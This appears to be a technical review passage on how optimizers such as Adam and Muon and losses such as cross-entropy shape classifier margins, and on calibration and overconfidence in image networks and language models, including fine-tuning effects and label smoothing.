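Adam averages the gradient over recent steps, which is called momentum, and divides the result by the recent gradient size plus the small constant ε. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) concluded in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam without momentum tends towards the Euclidean max-margin solution, as gradient descent does. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin on linear classifiers.

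Both results are correct, because Wang and colleagues assumed a positive ε and Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. In the example above, the gradient always points along (2, 1) and shrinks as the margin grows. If the running averages equal the current values and ε is 10⁻⁸, a gradient of (2, 1) × 10⁻⁶ gives a step whose components have a ratio of 1.005, close to the (1, 1) direction of the ℓ∞ norm. The ratio is 1.33 at (2, 1) × 10⁻⁸ and 1.98 at (2, 1) × 10⁻¹⁰. Once the gradients are far below ε, Adam divides by nearly the same number for every weight and behaves like gradient descent.

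The two limits therefore describe different stages of the same run, and training may end before reaching the second. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 random examples for a million steps. With ε at 10⁻⁸, Adam still approached the maximum ℓ∞ margin, much as it did with ε at zero.

Even with ε set to zero, the boundary that training reaches in a deep network also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* found an ℓ∞ bias when the learning rate falls quickly during training. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that this bias can disappear when the learning rate falls slowly or stays constant. For a homogeneous network of degree L and a learning rate proportional to t^α, Adam favors the ℓ∞ margin when α is below 1/L − 1. When α is above 1/L − 1/2, Adam maximizes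 a weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on the run. Between these thresholds, the ℓ∞ result holds if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries. With three layers, the thresholds are about −0.67 and −0.17, so a constant learning rate (α = 0) lies above both.

The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients, which keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each step under the common setting β₂ = 0.999. Above the upper threshold, new gradients shrink so fast that their total contribution to this average stays finite, even after adjusting for the decay of older contributions. The ratios between the denominators Adam uses for different weights then settle at values that depend partly on gradients from early in training. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a different fixed learning rate for each weight. Gronich and Vardi prove that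 for deep linear networks in this regime, there is no norm whose margin Adam maximizes in every run.

They also trained three-layer networks to classify 1,024 MNIST digits as odd or even. The learning rate that decayed fastest produced the largest ℓ∞ margins, while constant and nearly constant rates produced small, decreasing margins. In a second experiment, changing ε from zero to 10⁻⁸ made little difference until late in training, when the Euclidean margins rose.

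Batch size also affects which boundary Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that Adam, training a linear classifier on one example per step, reaches the Euclidean max-margin solution if all the coordinates of each example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). The gradient from such an example has equal-sized entries, so Adam's division changes its length but not its direction. Full-batch Adam first adds the gradients of all examples. The entries of the sum usually differ in size, and dividing by them pushes Adam towards the ℓ∞ solution.

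| Result | ε | Setting | Margin favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | positive | Homogeneous networks, no momentum | Euclidean |
| Zhang and colleagues | zero | Linear, full batch, falling learning rate | ℓ∞ |
| Baek and colleagues | zero | Linear, one example per step, equal-sized coordinates | Euclidean |
| Gronich and Vardi | zero | Homogeneous networks, full batch, learning rate above the upper threshold | Weighted Euclidean, different for each run |

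### Muon in theory and in practice

Muon, a newer optimizer used to train large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. In its ideal form, Muon sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, showed that ideal Muon reaches the largest margin relative to that norm.

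Computing the singular values exactly is expensive, so the standard version approximates the replacement. It divides the gradient by its Euclidean length plus a constant ε, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies this polynomial to each singular value five times:

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that on separable data, with a linear classifier and small enough steps, this version reaches the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent. (For matrices, the Euclidean norm is called the Frobenius norm.) Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the normalized singular values are so close to zero that the polynomial's cubic and fifth-power terms are negligible. Five applications of the polynomial then multiply every singular value by about 3.4445⁵, or 485, so their ratios barely change. Each step is therefore almost a multiple of the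 gradient. The remaining errors add up to a finite amount, which becomes insignificant as the weights grow.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single example, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Euclidean solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal entries. Standard Muon doesn't reach the spectral solution even with ε set to zero. The ratio of the first entry to the second ends up between 5/9 and 3/4, because five applications of the polynomial overcorrect and make the second entry larger. They prove that Muon reaches the spectral margin with a cubic polynomial instead, if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the training time. Their schedule requires 63 applications at step 300,000, compared with the usual five.

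### Losses with heavier tails

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept gradient descent as the optimizer and compared losses that keep falling as the margin grows, but at different speeds. If the slope of the loss shrinks faster than any inverse power of the margin, and some technical conditions hold, gradient descent still converges in direction to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. Cross-entropy meets this requirement, and so do some losses with tails heavier or lighter than exponential. Losses that shrink only as an inverse power of the margin generally lead to a different classifier.

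A small dataset shows why. After the sign flip, let the two training examples be at (1, 0) and (2, 6). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives the first example a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 2. Now take a loss that equals 1/m at a large margin m, so that the push from an example is 1/m². At weights of (3, 1), the margins are 3 and 12, and the pushes are 1/9 and 1/144. The resulting step is

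(1/9)(1, 0) + (1/144)(2, 6) = (0.125, 0.042)

which points along (3, 1) itself. Scaling up the weights shrinks both pushes by the same factor, so gradient descent keeps going in this direction forever. Under cross-entropy, the push from the second example would become negligible next to the first, and the weights would turn towards (1, 0).

The direction reached under the 1/m loss also depends on the number of examples. If the training data contain 100 copies of the example at (2, 6), the 1/m loss leads to a direction of about (1, 1.71), and the normalized margin falls to half its largest possible value. Under cross-entropy, the limit remains (1, 0). *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (Schliserman and Koren, 2022) cites a general result by Ji and colleagues that for a loss falling as m^(−a), the limiting margin can shrink as n^(−1/(a+1)), where n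 is the number of examples. For such losses, the paper proves a better guarantee on test error for stopping after about n steps than the limiting margin provides.

The loss must also keep rewarding larger margins. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero once every margin reaches 1. Nacson and colleagues point out that without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent on the hinge loss typically stops at a point that depends on where it started.

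### Giving some examples more weight

A common way to make a classifier pay more attention to certain examples, such as those from a rare class, is to multiply their loss by a constant. On separable data, this may have no effect on the limit. At a large margin m, multiplying an example's cross-entropy by c changes its push from exp(−m) to

c exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log c))

Giving an example weight c acts like reducing its margin by log c. This shift stays fixed while the margins grow without limit, so it doesn't affect the final direction of a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. The argument requires separable data, fixed positive weights on the examples, a loss with an exponential tail, and no penalty on the size of the classifier's weights. Baek and colleagues use a related argument for Adam, in which the example weights vary during training but stay between two positive bounds.

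However, training can take impractically long to get close to the limit. In the earlier illustration, the two nearest examples are at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). If the loss on the first is multiplied by 100, the classifier's weights eventually grow in the max-margin direction (1, 1), but the second weight stays larger than the first by log 100, or about 4.6. If the smaller margin is about log t after t steps, the direction is still 16 degrees off after a million steps, and getting within one degree would take more than 10¹¹³ steps. Reweighting can therefore affect a linear classifier in any run of realistic length, even though it leaves the limiting direction unchanged. It can also have a lasting effect if the classes overlap or weight decay keeps the margins finite.

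### When squared error finds the same boundary

Squared error can lead to the same boundary as cross-entropy, even though the weights stop growing under squared error. Suppose a linear classifier with a single output has a target of 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, reaches the shortest weight vector that fits every target exactly, if one exists. Every example then has a margin (output times target) of exactly 1. The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector with margins of at least 1, so the two coincide when all of its margins are exactly 1, meaning that all the examples are equally close to the boundary.

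For examples at (1, 0) and (3, 1), squared error leads to weights of (1, −2), which give both examples a margin of 1. The shorter weight vector (1, 0) gives them margins of 1 and 3. Squared error pulls the second example back towards the boundary, which reduces the normalized margin by more than half.

In very high dimensions, such conflicts can disappear because the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each example then needs its own positive contribution to the weights to reach a margin of 1, and raising one margin barely changes the others. For examples of equal length, it is enough that the absolute values of each one's inner products with the others sum to less than half its squared length. Suppose there are 100 examples with 40,000 coordinates, each randomly 1 or −1. For each example, this sum is typically about 15,800, below the limit of 20,000. With only 1,000 coordinates,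 the sum is about 2,500 and the limit is 500, so this test no longer guarantees that the two solutions coincide.

In low dimensions, the choice of loss can make a large difference to the boundary. In *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nar and Sastry (2019) trained a two-layer network on clusters of points in a plane, once with cross-entropy and once with squared error, keeping the data, architecture and optimizer the same. Cross-entropy produced much smaller margins across the six starting points they show. They also show linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy whose boundaries almost touch the training data.

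The intercept may explain why these linear classifiers seem to contradict the max-margin theorem. It is a constant b that a classifier adds to w·x so that its boundary need not pass through the origin. Soudry and colleagues note that if training treats b as another weight, gradient descent minimizes the combined length of w and b, which doesn't always give the widest gap between the classes. Suppose the classes have one example each, at (11, 1) and (9, 1). The boundary with the widest gap is where the first coordinate equals 10, a distance of 1 from both examples. It requires w = (1, 0) and b = −10, and the large b adds to the combined length. Gradient descent instead approaches the direction of w = (1, −5) and b = −5, which has a smaller combined length but a boundary within 0.2 of each example.

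Squared error reaches the same boundary when training starts from zero, so the narrow gap here comes from how the model represents the intercept. Subtracting the average input from both examples before training removes the problem, because the best intercept is then zero.

### What cross-entropy contributes by itself

On separable data, growth in scale is the only pressure beyond accuracy that follows from cross-entropy alone. Since no finite logits bring the loss to exactly zero, any optimizer that drives it towards zero must keep widening the gaps between the right logit and the wrong ones. How fast the gaps grow depends on the optimizer. Under gradient descent, they grow as log t. Gronich and Vardi show that they grow roughly in proportion to t under Adam with ε at zero and a learning rate above their lower threshold.

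The loss, the model and the optimizer together determine which boundary training favors. The exponential tail of cross-entropy makes the examples nearest the boundary dominate late training, but the optimizer determines which norm defines "nearest", and the model determines which weights count towards that norm. The loss would therefore only partly explain a wide Euclidean margin in a classifier trained with cross-entropy.

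## Confidence that outruns accuracy

Multiplying a classifier's logits by a number above one raises its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If the classifier gets every training example right, this brings its confidence on the training data closer to its accuracy. But it still makes mistakes on new examples, so its confidence there can end up well above its accuracy.

### Measuring the gap

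A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As Guo and colleagues put it, if a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

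ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.095. The classifier is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest. If it were certain of every prediction, the calibration error would equal its error rate, which is 24% here.

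A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that guesses and always reports a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The measured error also depends on how researchers group predictions into bins, so small differences between papers mean little.

### Larger networks and worse probabilities

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were badly calibrated. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. A small five-layer network from the 1990s was also well calibrated on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

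They then varied one design choice at a time. Calibration error grew as they made networks deeper or wider, even where accuracy improved. It also grew when they reduced weight decay, and calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower cross-entropy further by becoming more confident, and a larger network can become more confident than a smaller one. They said they couldn't claim causality from these comparisons.

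A single training run supports the explanation. When Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate of a 110-layer network at epoch 250, test error and test cross-entropy both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, test cross-entropy rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had overfitted in its probabilities but not in its predictions. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in their CIFAR-10 run.

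Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out examples. This changes the network's confidence but not its predictions. If a two-class network has a logit gap of 4, its confidence is 0.982. If it is right only 88% of the time at that gap, dividing by 2 gives a better confidence of 0.881. On most of the datasets that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling worked about as well as more elaborate corrections, or better. Much of the overconfidence therefore came from the overall scale of the logits, which cross-entropy keeps rewarding on separable data.

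### What changed in later image models

The trend towards worse calibration did not continue. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the convolutions of older image networks.

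Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error, but they were also more accurate. Size did not explain the differences between families, since at any given accuracy Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of convolutional networks. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain them either. After temperature scaling, one BiT model had a calibration error of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Training for longer, however, made BiT models more accurate and worse calibrated, as in the 2017 run. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explains much of the remaining difference between families.

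Some newer models are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so most of ConvNeXt's error, too, came from the scale of its probabilities.

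Growth in logit scale clearly doesn't determine the outcome of every training run. The newer models combine new architectures with large-scale pretraining, heavy alteration of the training images and several forms of regularization, and Hekler and colleagues did not separate their effects. Altering the images could plausibly cause underconfidence, because a network trained on distorted images may learn confidence that is too low for clean ones. The pattern also depended on the data. When the team fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on four sets of medical images, the less accurate models were again worse calibrated.

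### Overconfidence with plenty of data

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that a classifier can be overconfident without being overparameterized. Overparameterization is a common explanation for overconfidence because a network that can fit every training label can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. The paper instead studies logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy, when there are many more training examples than weights. The labels also follow a logistic model, so the classifier would be perfectly calibrated if it found the true weights.

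Bai and colleagues consider a classifier with d weights trained on n examples, where both numbers grow while d/n stays at a small fixed value. At every confidence level above 0.5, the classifier's confidence exceeds its accuracy by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples per weight roughly halves the excess.

The excess comes from errors in estimating the weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), so only the first coordinate of an input affects its label. Chance patterns in the training labels make the second coordinate look relevant, and the fitted weights are (1, 0.5). When the classifier reports a probability of 0.9 for an input, the weighted sum of its coordinates under the fitted weights is 2.20, but part of that sum can come from a large second coordinate. If the coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the first coordinate averages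 only 1.76 among such inputs, and the classifier is right about 84% of the time.

In general, let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted weights and θ the angle between them. When the classifier reports p, the true probability is the average over a standard normal variable Z of

σ( (|w*| / |ŵ|) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + |w*| sin θ · Z )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Fitted weights that are too long, or that point in the wrong direction, make the factor in front of σ⁻¹(p) smaller and bring the true probability closer to one half. In the example this factor is 0.8. The random term lowers the average a little further, because σ flattens out at high values.

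Simulations with 100 weights and 400 to 10,000 examples closely matched the theory. A linear classifier trained on 25,000 images from five of the CIFAR-10 classes was also overconfident. It was still overconfident when Bai and colleagues replaced the real labels with labels drawn from a fitted linear model, so the wrong form of model could not be the only cause.

Overconfidence therefore doesn't require overparameterization. Here the classes overlap in the training data, so cross-entropy has a finite minimum, and the excess confidence shrinks as data accumulate. Overconfidence is also not universal, since a classifier with a specially constructed replacement for σ and a matching loss was slightly underconfident at probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

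### Stopping before the labels fit

Overparameterization isn't sufficient for overconfidence either, if training stops at a suitable time. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear classifier with at least as many dimensions as training examples. The labels are noisy, meaning that an input determines only the probability of each label. The training data are still separable, because the classifier has enough weights to fit the noise.

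The earlier input has label A 80% of the time, but it might appear only once in the training data, with label A. In that case, training keeps widening the gap between the logits of A and B. Once the gap passes log 4, the expected loss on new examples of the same input rises, and it reaches about 4.0 at a gap of 20.

Wu and colleagues proved that for every problem of the type they studied, some stopping time brings the expected loss on new examples close to its minimum as the training set grows. The predicted probabilities then approach the true ones. In the simplest version, training stops when the training loss first drops to the level that the true weights would give. Until then, gradient descent from zero stays close enough to the true weights that its weight vector is at most about twice as long as theirs. Lowering the training loss further would mean fitting the observed labels better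 than the true probabilities do, and so fitting noise.

The theorem shows what well-tuned stopping can achieve, but it doesn't provide a practical rule because nobody knows the true weights in advance. A designer can instead monitor cross-entropy on held-out examples.

If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new examples grows without limit. The calibration error, which Wu and colleagues define as the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant. The same holds for any sequence of weights that grows without bound while its direction converges, so it doesn't depend on the max-margin boundary. The predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 for almost every input, which is wrong wherever the true probability lies in between.

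### When longer training helps accuracy

Early stopping improved accuracy as well as calibration in this setting. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, test error was low at a suitable stopping time and rose as the classifier went on to fit every training label. Wu and colleagues also proved that when only a few directions matter and the number of dimensions somewhat exceeds the number of examples n, any classifier that fits every training label has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Going from a thousand examples to a trillion only halves this lower bound, whereas early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error.

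In the two CIFAR runs, by contrast, test error fell during the later part of training. Label noise probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues study data in which a constant share of the labels contradict even the best possible prediction, and a classifier can fit those labels only by misplacing its boundary. Most photographs in a curated dataset have one clearly correct label, so fitting the last few examples is more likely to help the network learn a real pattern. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier results for noiseless data imply no benefit from early stopping, and that under some conditions a max-margin classifier predicts well despite fitting noisy labels. Their model is also linear, with fixed inputs, while a deep network can keep improving its internal features.

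A network can be poorly calibrated even when every image has an unambiguous label. If it is right on 91% of new images but certain of all its predictions, its calibration error is 0.09. Longer training can therefore improve accuracy while worsening calibration.

### Repeated and fresh examples

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) compares two training runs with the same network and amount of training but different amounts of data. Both runs trained a small Vision Transformer to distinguish cars from trucks in synthetic images. One went through the same 10,000 images 100 times. The other drew 10,000 new images for each of its 100 passes, a million in all.

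In the first run, calibration error was below 0.05 on both training and test images early on, while the test error was still above 20%. After about 1,000 training steps, the network began to do better on the training images than on the test images. Its calibration error fell to zero on the training images but rose on the test images until it was close to the test error, because nearly every confidence was close to 1. With fresh images, the test calibration error stayed low throughout.

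Both runs used the same loss function and network size, so neither can explain the difference alone. The second run had less repetition and more distinct examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Across several other architectures, Carrell and colleagues found that the gap between test and training calibration error was no larger than the gap between test and training error. They present this as an empirical pattern with exceptions.

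The network in the first run was well calibrated on the data that its loss measured. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a general reason. A classifier is nearly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment to its outputs, such as lowering every high probability slightly, would reduce cross-entropy much. Deep networks are flexible enough that training plausibly makes most of these adjustments. But the result applies to whichever data determine the loss. If those are repeated examples that the network has memorized, it becomes calibrated on them by making near-certain predictions.

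### Why pretraining can give calibrated language models

Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses so much text that a model sees most passages only once or a few times, so each new batch is close to a fresh sample, like the images in Carrell and colleagues' second run. If the model becomes too sure of one continuation, the next batches will contain others, and the loss will rise.

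*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) expresses this as a derivative. Take the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, multiply their probabilities by s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to one. Let q be the total probability that the model originally gave to the set, and f the frequency of these responses in the data. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy becomes

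−f log s + log(1 − q + sq)

Its slope at s = 1 is q − f, which is the model's miscalibration on that set. If the model gives the set a probability of 0.7 but the set's frequency is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, and making s slightly smaller reduces the loss. Training should therefore remove the discrepancy in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. When training uses fresh text, f is close to the frequency in new text. For a single answer that training repeats until the model has memorized it, f is 1, so raising the answer's probability always reduces the loss.

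Measurements on base models, which have had only pretraining, agree with this account. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on more than 22,000 factual questions. The models answered only 46% to 58% of the questions correctly, but they were seldom confident when wrong, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.017 to 0.097.

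A model that is calibrated on individual tokens isn't necessarily calibrated on whole answers, since it can express the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers into classes, for example by meaning, and proposes a condition under which a base model is calibrated on these classes. The model must be able to estimate how its answers will divide among the classes, because it can shift probability between them only one token at a time. The explanation also assumes that pretraining leaves no easy improvement on any one type of question, which is a stronger requirement than leaving none on average.

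If a model matched human text perfectly, the uncertainty in its own writing would equal its cross-entropy on human writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) found that uncertainty per token instead rises as models generate longer texts and their errors accumulate. Errors accumulated at about the same rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

### What fine-tuning does to calibration

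After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on a smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample answers by minimizing cross-entropy, often over several passes. Developers may then use preference training, which relies on pairs of better and worse responses, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own responses.

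Calibration often gets much worse between the base model and the finished one. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the finished versions of the same five models had calibration errors between 0.262 and 0.400. Wrong answers given with at least 0.95 confidence were 10 to 35 times as common as in the base models. The comparison doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning from the later stages, so it doesn't show what cross-entropy contributed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces a similar result from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

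Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B, with the same training questions. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average calibration error across seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and preference training both made the model's confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the objectives: cross-entropy rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the data, but a reward can favor putting nearly all the probability on the response that scores best.

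The test conditions favored supervised fine-tuning. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it had overconfidence to correct. The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so cross-entropy directly rewarded calibrated answers to those questions.

Under ordinary conditions the results are mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 ways of deriving a confidence score from a language model's outputs, using six models and three tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores became less reliable in 112 of the 216 combinations and more reliable in the other 104. Reliability here means how well a score ranks better answers above worse ones. This differs from calibration error, because a model that became uniformly overconfident would still rank its answers the same way.

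### More training, fewer answers found

Repeated fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone can make a model too confident, with a large practical cost. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B for four epochs on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The model learned to give answers directly, without showing any reasoning. On 500 test problems, they measured how often at least one of N sampled answers was correct:

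| Epoch | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Success with one sample rose throughout training, while success with about 4,000 samples fell by nearly 20 points. The second measure matters when a program can check answers, as with computer-checked proofs or code with tests, because one correct answer among thousands is then enough.

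On a single problem, the two measures cannot move in opposite directions. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, the chance of finding it within N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which increases with p. But the measures can move in opposite directions across several problems. Chen and colleagues compare two models on two problems. The first always solves one problem and never the other, so its success rate is 50% however many samples it draws. The second gives the correct answer to each problem with probability 0.1, so it succeeds 10% of the time with one sample, about 81% with 16, and almost always with 100.

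As training went on, the fine-tuned model assigned more and more probability to its most likely answer on each test problem, and by the end most of these high-confidence answers were wrong. When such an answer is wrong, drawing more samples mostly repeats the same mistake.

If training could measure cross-entropy on the test problems, the loss would not favor this outcome. In the two-problem example, the first model has an infinite loss because it gives one correct answer a probability of zero, while the second has a loss of 2.30. But training measures the loss on problems whose answers the model can memorize, and high confidence in those answers carries no penalty. The high confidence then extends to problems that the model cannot solve, as it did to the new images in the experiment by Carrell and colleagues.

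Easy problems contributed most to the damage. Early in the first epoch, training steps on problems of every difficulty raised the model's chance of solving a problem within 256 samples. Near the end of that epoch, steps on the easiest problems lowered that chance, even though the model had not seen those problems before.

### A loss for repeated sampling

Chen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the chance of finding the correct answer at least once in N samples:

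−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger N, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The factor F is close to 1 when p is far below 1/N and close to 0 when p is far above it. With N = 256, F is 0.88 at a probability of 0.001, 0.21 at 0.01, and about 0.00003 at 0.05. Once the model has a 5% chance of giving the correct answer, 256 samples will almost certainly include it, so the loss has practically no further effect on that problem, whereas cross-entropy would keep pushing the probability towards 1.

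Models trained with this loss were less confident and found more answers when they drew many samples. A model trained for a large number of samples, N, did worse when it could draw only a few, and results were best when N was close to the number used in testing.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, found the same trade-off with another model, Mistral-7B. They trained it for two epochs with cross-entropy, then continued with either cross-entropy or the modified loss at N = 64. The modified loss lowered success with one sample from 15.8% to 13.5% and raised success within 64 samples from 59.8% to 67.6%. The standard errors were about 1.6 points for one sample and 2.2 for 64, so the improvement is clearer than the decline. They also derived a version for majority voting, in which the model gives its most frequent answer. This version concentrates training on problems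 where the correct answer is close to winning the vote. With 16 votes, it raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.9%, a difference not much larger than the standard error.

Cross-entropy did much less harm when Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on worked solutions, so that it reasoned before answering. Between the third and fifth epochs, success within 64 samples fell only from 61.7% to 60.9%, and the model's confidence in its favorite answers rose less. An approximate version of the modified loss raised success within 64 samples to 64.3% after five epochs, but lowered success with one sample to 7.8%, compared with 9.9% under cross-entropy.

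Applying the modified loss directly to theorem proving, where a program checks every step, raised the share of theorems proved on the MiniF2F benchmark only from 37.4% to 38.7%. Chen and colleagues then trained five models, one with ordinary cross-entropy and four with different limits on the model's confidence at each step of a proof. Together the five proved 43.6% of the theorems, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model alone using the same total number of samples. Some of that gain may come from combining several models, since the comparison did not include five models all trained with cross-entropy.

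## Label smoothing, focal loss and other ways to weaken the pressure

Researchers can learn what a surplus pressure does by weakening it and seeing what else changes. If a network is just as accurate when trained with a new loss that gives less reward for widening its logit gaps, the extra width contributed nothing to accuracy in that setting. If accuracy changes, the cause may be the weaker pressure or anything else the new loss altered. Researchers have made many such comparisons using label smoothing, focal loss and flooding, mostly to try to improve calibration.

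### A finite target for the logit gap

Label smoothing trains a network to give the right class a probability slightly below 1. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) gives the right class a target of 1 − α + α/K and each wrong class a target of α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is often 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others.

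The gradient for each logit is still the predicted probability minus the target, so it reaches zero when the two are equal. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits. The best gap d between the right logit and each wrong one therefore satisfies exp(d) = (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K), which gives

d = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

At α = 0.1, the best gap is about 4.5 for ten classes and 9.1 for 1,000. The table shows how the two losses change with the gap for ten classes when all the wrong logits are equal.

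| Gap | Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Loss with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 (optimum) | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.723 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.00006 | 1.080 |

When the gap exceeds its best value, gradient descent shrinks it. At a gap of 8, for example, the gradient on the right logit is 0.997 − 0.91 = 0.087, so gradient descent lowers that logit. Smoothing has the same effect as the conflicting labels discussed earlier, as if each training image appeared 100 times, 91 times with the right label and once with each of the other nine. At the optimum, the wrong classes together keep 9% of the probability, which prevents the rounding errors that stopped learning in the arithmetic tasks.

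But label smoothing also adds a pressure, because its loss is lowest when every wrong class has the same probability. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, so it doesn't matter how the model divides the rest among the wrong ones.

### Calibration improves and accuracy barely moves

Müller and colleagues trained image networks with and without smoothing at α = 0.1. Accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. Calibration error fell much more, as it did when they left the loss alone and applied temperature scaling after training:

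| Task | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
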